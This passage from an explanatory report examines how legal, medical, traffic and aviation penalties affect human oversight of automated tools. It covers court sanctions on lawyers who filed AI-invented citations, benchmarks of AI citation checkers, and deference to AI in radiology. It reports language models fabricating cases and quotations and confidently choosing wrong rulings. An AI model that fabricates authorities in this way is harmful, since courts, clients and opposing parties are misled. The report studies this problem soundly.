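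Eight months after the Johnson ruling, a court in the same federal district was dealing with another set of made-up citations. *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026) records that the lawyer responsible admitted a "lack of diligence". The case shows that a severe and well-publicised sanction nearby did not prevent every such error, though one case does not show that other lawyers in the district ignored the ruling.

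Some judges have made the same mistake, even though they know about these sanctions from imposing them. In October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose temporary order had cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation. A law clerk had used AI to draft the order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted using ChatGPT for an order that cited two fictitious cases.

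Pfefferkorn notes that many lawyers don't know the tools invent cases, and that others are short of time or staff. About 90% of the law firms in her cases were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so this doesn't prove they are more careless than large firms. But they may have nobody else to check a brief, and a bigger fine won't give them more time.

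### Penalties for the error and penalties for lying about it

The harshest sanctions often punish what lawyers did after someone found the fake citation. In Mata, the judge based the finding of bad faith on "conscious avoidance" and on false and misleading statements to the court. In Lnu, a lawyer denied three times to the appeals judges that AI had been used, then conceded that it was possible, and the court said that its discipline was "owed to this repeated failure of candor". A Colorado lawyer suspended in 2023 had falsely blamed an intern. In Couvrette, the lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the legal claims that depended on them, and the judge called this a "coverup".

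Vaquill AI's tracker describes courts criticising lawyers' evasions or unconvincing explanations in at least nine of the 19 matters it lists. In one of these, the court said it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. The lawyer in a Wyoming case who promptly withdrew the motions and admitted using AI was still fined $3,000 and removed from the case, although the judge counted this honesty in the lawyer's favour. Johnson v. Dunn is an exception, since the lawyers were candid and were still removed from the case.

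The sanctions are therefore a poor test of whether a heavier penalty for failing to check would work. Lawyers know when they are lying to a judge, so the threat of suspension may well encourage honesty. But a lawyer who reads about the suspension in Lnu may learn to confess quickly without learning to look up cases.

If courts punished the initial error as heavily as lying about it, a lawyer who discovered a fake citation would have less to lose by hiding it. Lighter penalties for lawyers who admit the error reduce that temptation and help courts and opponents correct the record sooner. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions whether severe public sanctions like those in Johnson v. Dunn are the right response, because they can damage careers and might discourage responsible use of a valuable technology.

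### Automatic citation checking

Software could make courts far more likely to catch invented citations, without any increase in fines. A court could run each brief through a program when it was filed and return it if a cited case did not exist. Lawyers could use the same program before filing, which would also make checking easier for them. Opposing lawyers and clerks would check less carefully as fakes became rare, but the program would still check every brief.

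Liu and colleagues tested how well AI detects citation errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, inserted errors into half, and added 300 case descriptions written by language models. Of the 4,499 citations in the full set, 1,107 contained an error. The best system they tested, which used GPT-5 (an older model by late 2026) and could search legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors. It reliably found cases that did not exist and names that did not match the citation. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

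But the system raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55.0%. If both measures cover the same citations, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. That share would be lower in ordinary briefs, where far fewer than a quarter of citations are wrong. The system sometimes failed because it lacked access to page numbers and other legal data, so opening up that data would help.

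Checking whether a real case supports an argument is harder than checking that it exists. Demir gave models 5,314 passages from court opinions and asked which of several rulings each passage was citing. In 1,670 of them, Demir removed the correct answer, so the models should have chosen "none". Six ordinary language models picked a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of these cases. The most cautious model did so in 30%. It was a newer type that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the cases where the right ruling was available. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a second model agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more passages to a person for review.

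A program that only checks whether cited cases exist would miss a large part of the problem. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, a lawyer or litigant cited a real authority that did not support their point. Lawyers might also start to rely on the program and be less inclined to read the cases once they were sure that all of them existed, much as Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the steering-wheel sensor without watching the road.

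Some lawyers have relied on AI to check AI output. In Noland, a California case from 2025, a lawyer "enhanced" a brief with ChatGPT and ran it through other AI platforms to look for errors, but never read the result. The appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer in Flycatcher put the brief through three rounds of AI review but did not personally check the citations. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist.

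Looking up each citation in a database of real decisions would have caught those 14, because the lookup does not depend on a language model's judgement. Courts could require it for every brief and leave lawyers to read the cases that pass. Regulators have so far concentrated on the lawyer's duty. Texas has proposed that people who sign filings vouch for their citations, and the State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify them. Rule 11 already requires much the same, and repeating the requirement will not expose a fake case unless a person or program looks it up.

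## Liability, enforcement and error reporting in medicine, road traffic and aviation

Doctors, drivers and pilots faced penalties for their errors long before they worked with AI, and researchers have measured what happens when those penalties change. Few of the errors they studied involved an automated tool, so this research is only indirect evidence about automation complacency. But it deals with real lawsuits, fines and licences, which laboratory experiments on accountability can't reproduce.

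### Malpractice liability and the quality of care

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient must show that the doctor had a duty to treat them, fell below professional standards and caused an injury that a court can compensate. Researchers can't randomly expose doctors to lawsuits, so they treat changes in state law as natural experiments, such as the caps many states have placed on jury awards for pain and suffering.

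Suppose avoidable injuries rise from 10 to 12 per 1,000 patients in states that adopt a cap on damages, and from 10 to 11 in states that don't. Researchers subtract the second rise from the first and attribute one extra injury per 1,000 patients to the cap. They assume that injuries would have risen equally in both groups if no state had adopted a cap. A cap makes the penalty lighter without changing what counts as negligence, so studies of caps come close to isolating the effect of a penalty's severity.

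Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies of caps on damages and other measures of legal risk, such as insurance premiums and past claims. Some of the studies covered more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, including injuries to the baby | 16 | 9 | 7 |
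| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. An editorial in the same journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that combining subtle legal changes with such different measures of risk may have biased the review towards finding no association. It also noted that doctors' understanding of the law is incomplete and doesn't track their actual exposure to liability. A doctor who has never heard of a cap on damages can't respond to it. This may explain the weak results, but a legislature that wanted to raise penalties would face the same problem, because the same doctors would have to notice the increase.

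In a newer review of more than 100 pieces of evidence, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) find that caps on damages for pain and suffering tend to reduce doctors' legal risk, generally without making patients worse off. They also warn that a finding of no effect may only mean that the data were too noisy to reveal one. A hospital association funded the work, and hospitals have an interest in caps.

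The main evidence that liability deters harm comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which found higher rates of preventable injuries and complications in hospitals after states adopted caps on damages. The states studied were Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina, according to Jotwell, an online law journal. If the result is right, the threat of a lawsuit was preventing some harm, even though most doctors have insurance. But the study covered only five states, and other studies of caps have found no change in deaths after hospital treatment.

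The American military is a more extreme test because active-duty patients treated on base can't sue their doctors or the government, while their families can. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber of the records of nearly 12 million people. Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse health. These patients were healthier than most, and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary than to be paid per test.

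Doctors who fear a lawsuit order more tests, and the extra tests seem to find little that matters. These doctors resemble a reviewer who raises an alarm on weaker evidence but looks no more carefully. With an AI tool, the same fear could lead a doctor to follow up every mark the tool makes without searching more thoroughly where it has marked nothing.

Malpractice law is a weak test of whether penalties on individuals deter errors, because insurance pays the damages and premiums usually don't depend on a doctor's own record. Doctors still bear the stress, the lost time and the harm to their reputation. A prison sentence or the loss of a licence would hurt much more, and these studies can't show what effect either would have.

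Changing the standard of care the law expects may improve care more than changing the damages. Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, compare a cap on damages to a change in the speeding fine and a new standard of care to a change in the speed limit. They studied states that began judging doctors by national practice instead of local custom. Quality rose substantially where care had been below the national norm and the change raised the legal standard, but it didn't fall where care had been above the norm and the change lowered the standard. Caps on damages had an effect on quality close to zero.

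For AI tools, this suggests that a specific duty, such as requiring doctors to record their own reading before seeing the tool's, might achieve more than larger damages awards. A doctor can follow such a rule without suspecting that the tool is wrong. But the doctors in Frakes and Jena's study were moving towards practices that others already followed, and no such national practice yet exists for many AI tools.

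### When agreeing with a wrong AI is safer for the doctor

American courts generally judge doctors by the customs of their profession. If most radiologists come to accept an AI's output, accepting it may become the custom, and a radiologist who overrules the AI will find that decision harder to defend if the patient is harmed. Liability would then encourage the deference that causes commission errors.

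Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this could happen. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. One group read nothing about AI, and four others read different information about an AI that had examined the same scan. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that jurors treated a radiologist whose AI had also missed the problem about the same as one who had worked without AI. They were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the problem. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by an AI radiology company, says that 72.9% blamed the radiologist in that case.

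*Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an earlier experiment on treatment advice. Participants judged doctors who had accepted an AI's advice more favourably, even if the advice harmed the patient. This preference was particularly strong when the AI had recommended standard care.

This could distort a doctor's choice. Suppose an AI recommends a drug that harms 12% of patients, and the doctor correctly believes that another drug, which harms 10%, is safer. Every harmed patient sues for $100,000, and juries find against 50% of doctors who followed the AI and 75% of those who overruled it.

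| Doctor's choice | Patients harmed | Doctor liable if harm occurs | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 12% | 50% | $6,000 |
| Overrule the AI | 10% | 75% | $7,500 |

Following the AI is worse for patients but saves the doctor $1,500 on average. It is safer for the doctor unless the AI's drug harms more than 15% of patients. A conscientious doctor may still overrule the AI, but only if they would give up more than $75,000 to avoid harming a patient. If damages double to $200,000, that figure rises to $150,000. The heavier penalty makes following the AI more attractive because it increases the existing bias toward doing so.

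These percentages are invented, and real juries also hear expert witnesses and deliberate. But part of the bias is hard to avoid in any system that punishes bad outcomes. A doctor who overrules a wrong AI and saves the patient gets no credit in court, because nobody has an injury to sue over.

Fear of liability can also make doctors defer to an AI when they think it has raised a false alarm. If an AI flags a scan that looks healthy to the radiologist, ordering another test protects the radiologist from being accused of ignoring the AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes a warning that patients then bear the cost and anxiety of the follow-up.

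In the 2025 experiment, telling jurors what share of the AI's "normal" or "abnormal" findings were wrong reduced the bias, making them less likely to side with the patient. A radiologist who dismisses a warning looks much less careless if most such warnings are false.

The order of work also matters to jurors. In a 2026 follow-up, 282 participants considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the treatment that followed made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, with the AI's help, than when the radiologist had read it once. The error was the same in both versions, so jurors seem to have given credit for a more careful process. If real juries do the same, liability could encourage double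 reading, but it could also lead radiologists to rush the first reading and do it mainly for legal protection.

### Cameras, licence points and larger fines

The certainty and severity of punishment are easier to separate in traffic enforcement than in malpractice law, because the police can change the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine independently. Nagin found that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than a harsher sentence does. He also points out that certainty depends on the separate probabilities of being caught, convicted and punished, and that raising one may deter people more than raising another.

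Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used data from speed cameras near Prague that recorded every passing car. Drivers got a ticket if they exceeded the limit by 14 km/h, and above a second threshold the fine rose from about $40 to $85. Drivers just above and just below each threshold are presumably very similar, so differences in their later driving should reflect the ticket or the larger fine.

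Getting a ticket cut the share of trips above the speed limit from 30% to 20% and the chance of another ticket by 70%, and drivers hadn't returned to their old habits two years later. More than doubling the fine made no significant difference on average, although it did when conditions favoured fast driving. In a later study, Dušek and Traxler found no robust sign that tickets worked better if they arrived sooner. This casts some doubt on the importance of prompt punishment, at least for postal delays. A warning that sounds while a driver is looking at a phone is different, because it can interrupt the behaviour itself.

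In Finland, speeding fines depend on income once a driver exceeds the limit by more than 20 km/h. For drivers in the top quarter of incomes, crossing that threshold adds about €500 to the fine. If they knew the rule and cared about the money, many should drive just below the threshold. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no clustering there, even among high earners. A similar study in Germany, where fines are the same for everyone, did find clustering, so drivers may respond to a rule that is simple enough to remember.

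In Finland, a fine that was €200 higher on average reduced reoffending by about 15% over the next six months, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after a year. This is stronger evidence that severity deters than the Czech study provides, possibly because the increase was larger. However, drivers who hadn't yet paid the higher fine didn't respond to it. The Finnish results therefore support specific deterrence, while the case for punishing people who miss a tool's failure rests mainly on general deterrence.

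Across countries, moderate increases in traffic fines seem to work better than small or very large ones. Elvik's (2016) meta-analysis, *Association between increase in fixed penalties and road safety outcomes*, combined nine studies of compliance. According to Goldenbeld's summary in *Increasing traffic fines*, raising fines by up to 50% had no effect on violations, while raising them by 50% to 100% was associated with 15% fewer violations. Elvik found no reduction for increases above 100%. It would be odd if a very large increase deterred nobody while a smaller one worked, so the pattern may come from differences between the few studies. Police may also hesitate to impose fines they consider excessive. In four studies of accidents, higher fines were associated with between less than 1% and 12% fewer fatal accidents, but most of the research controlled poorly for other causes.

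Norwegian data suggest that the severity and certainty of penalties work together. Elvik and Christensen (2004) found that higher penalties didn't appear to improve compliance with speed limits except where there were speed cameras, but higher penalties for not wearing a seat belt were associated with more seat belt use. Unlike watching a road for two hours, fastening a belt is a single easy act at the start of a journey, much like putting a phone in a locker before a shift.

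Penalty points, which can lead to drivers losing their licences, have a short-lived effect. Castillo Manzano and Castro Nuño (2012), in *Driving licenses based on points systems*, found that accidents, deaths and injuries fell by 15% to 20% at first, but that the benefit seemed to wear off within eighteen months. They blame a lack of enforcement. Without enough enforcement, drivers probably learned from experience that they were rarely caught.

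A conviction may also make people drive more safely in general. Travelwest's *Traffic-law enforcement & its relationship with risk of death from crashes* describes a study of more than 10 million people in which each conviction reduced the risk of a fatal crash by 35% over the following month. Fatal crashes have many causes besides the offence that led to the conviction, so some of these drivers may have become more attentive, or they may just have driven more slowly or less often.

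These results apply best to choices that a machine can detect. Speeding is usually a choice, and drivers can see their speed on the speedometer. Holding a phone while the car steers itself and filing a brief without looking up its citations are similar. Drivers have no such gauge for their attention when it drifts, so the large effect of cameras on speeding is a poor guide to what cameras could do about inattention. In-car monitoring with lockouts comes closest to a speed camera for attention, but drivers in the Tesla trial mostly learned to satisfy the sensor.

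### Error reports under threat of punishment

Penalties can also discourage people from sharing information needed to prevent the next error. When someone misses a tool's failure and nothing bad happens, that person may be the only one who knows. A report could warn other users that the tool fails more often than they think, but if reporting an error can lead to punishment, keeping quiet is usually safer for that person.

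NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses this with limited immunity. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the American aviation regulator generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent record of violations can't use it. The 143 incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem were reported to this system, so some of the best evidence on complacency in real cockpits exists because pilots could describe their errors at little risk.

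In 1997, a freedom of information request forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration of Denmark (2007). In 2001, parliament unanimously changed the law to make reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that breaching the confidentiality of a report is an offence.

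*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, states that reports of flight safety problems rose by more than 75% under this system. Of the 3,617 reports in 2002, about 870 were in a new air traffic control category, which covered problems that staff had not previously reported. Many reports described situations that could have led to an aircraft or vehicle entering a runway by mistake, and the authorities acted on them.

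Denmark's reform made it illegal not to report and also removed the punishment for what people reported, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. It moved the penalty from making an error to concealing it, which people do knowingly. Courts do something similar when they punish lawyers more heavily for lying about an invented citation than for filing it.

In 2000, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. FlightGlobal cites the effect on incident reporting at the Dutch air traffic agency as evidence that punishment leads people to keep quiet. FlightGlobal journalist Moxon quotes Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, as saying that unwarranted prosecution produces a "don't get caught" culture with few reports.

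Dekker and Laursen likewise conclude that reporting systems receive far more reports after becoming confidential, and that reports fall dramatically or stop when contributors face exposure in court. Medicine has the same problem. American hospital staff have long given some of their least favourable survey answers to questions about whether the hospital holds mistakes against people. These surveys measure fear of punishment but can't show how many errors go unreported because of it.

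More reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. A Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that for every incident a controller reports, probably more than ten go unreported. If 1,100 incidents produce 100 reports, a rise to 175 could mean that staff now report 16% of incidents instead of 9%, or that incidents have risen by 75% and staff report the same share as before. The Danish paper contains no accident figures, and accidents in a small country are too rare for two years of data to show whether safety improved.

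Safety can also improve without more reports. An independent study, described in another FlightGlobal article, found that European air traffic management had become safer in every respect except incident reporting. The study partly measured countries' compliance with safety requirements, so it may have missed problems that only reports would reveal. There is strong evidence that fear of punishment reduces reporting. It is plausible, but much less certain, that the lost reports lead to more accidents.

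This harm could be especially great for AI tools. A company can count how often its software crashes, but it may not know that the software gave confident wrong advice unless a user reports it. If users risk their licences by admitting they followed that advice, fewer will report it. The company and other users will then think the software is more reliable than it is, and will check it less.

### Reckless conduct and "just culture"

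"Just culture" is an attempt to encourage honest reporting without protecting people who knowingly endanger others, as removing all penalties would. A 2014 European Union law defines it as a culture that doesn't punish aviation staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The law's protection for people who report doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

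By this standard, an officer who copies coordinates from a screen without noticing the letters "DR" deserves protection, while an operator who streams a television show in a test car doesn't. The case for a penalty is strongest for the operator, because streaming a show is a decision, its danger is obvious in advance, and an employer can detect it with a camera. Punishing it needn't discourage many useful reports, since people who watch television at work are unlikely to report themselves anyway. It also reassures careful colleagues that they aren't making up for someone who ignores the rules.

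Automation makes the line harder to draw, because people stop checking a reliable tool gradually. A radiologist may skip one check on a busy day, get away with it and skip more the next week, without ever deciding to stop checking. After a year, an investigator could describe the result as gross negligence or as normal practice in the department. The law's reference to training helps to separate the two. If the employer never taught its staff how the tool fails, or set targets that left no time for checks, their conduct is consistent with their training, even if it looks terrible afterwards.

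Who decides what counts as gross negligence also matters. Staff may trust their manager's judgement but not a prosecutor's, and the European law doesn't override national criminal law. A controller who isn't sure whether a mistake will count as gross negligence has reason not to report it. Harsher sentences for recklessness can therefore discourage people from reporting honest mistakes, unless the boundary between the two is clear and prosecutors respect it.

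### Penalties on employers and manufacturers

Employers and manufacturers are better placed than users to respond to a penalty, but there is little evidence that they do. Frakes and Jena cite a 2010 review of product liability by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who found no convincing evidence that fear of lawsuits, as distinct from market pressures, makes products safer. Lawsuits may make manufacturers more careful in ways that are hard to measure, but the evidence for manufacturer liability is not much better than the evidence for penalizing users.

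In the military study, patients who couldn't sue their doctors also couldn't sue the government that employed those doctors. The study found no evidence that removing both threats made care worse. However, a military hospital still has inspectors and superiors, and it has no shareholders to worry about a large damages award.

A penalty on an organisation also has to reach the person who can prevent the error. In Dušek and Traxler's study, speeding fell on average as soon as a ticket arrived, though drivers of company cars seemed to respond slightly less readily. Someone may have to pass the ticket on to them first. Similarly, a fine on a hospital for a missed cancer could come out of a budget that no radiologist sees. The fine is more likely to work if the people who pay it also choose the software, set the number of scans per hour and decide whether readers see the AI's marks before or after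 their own search.
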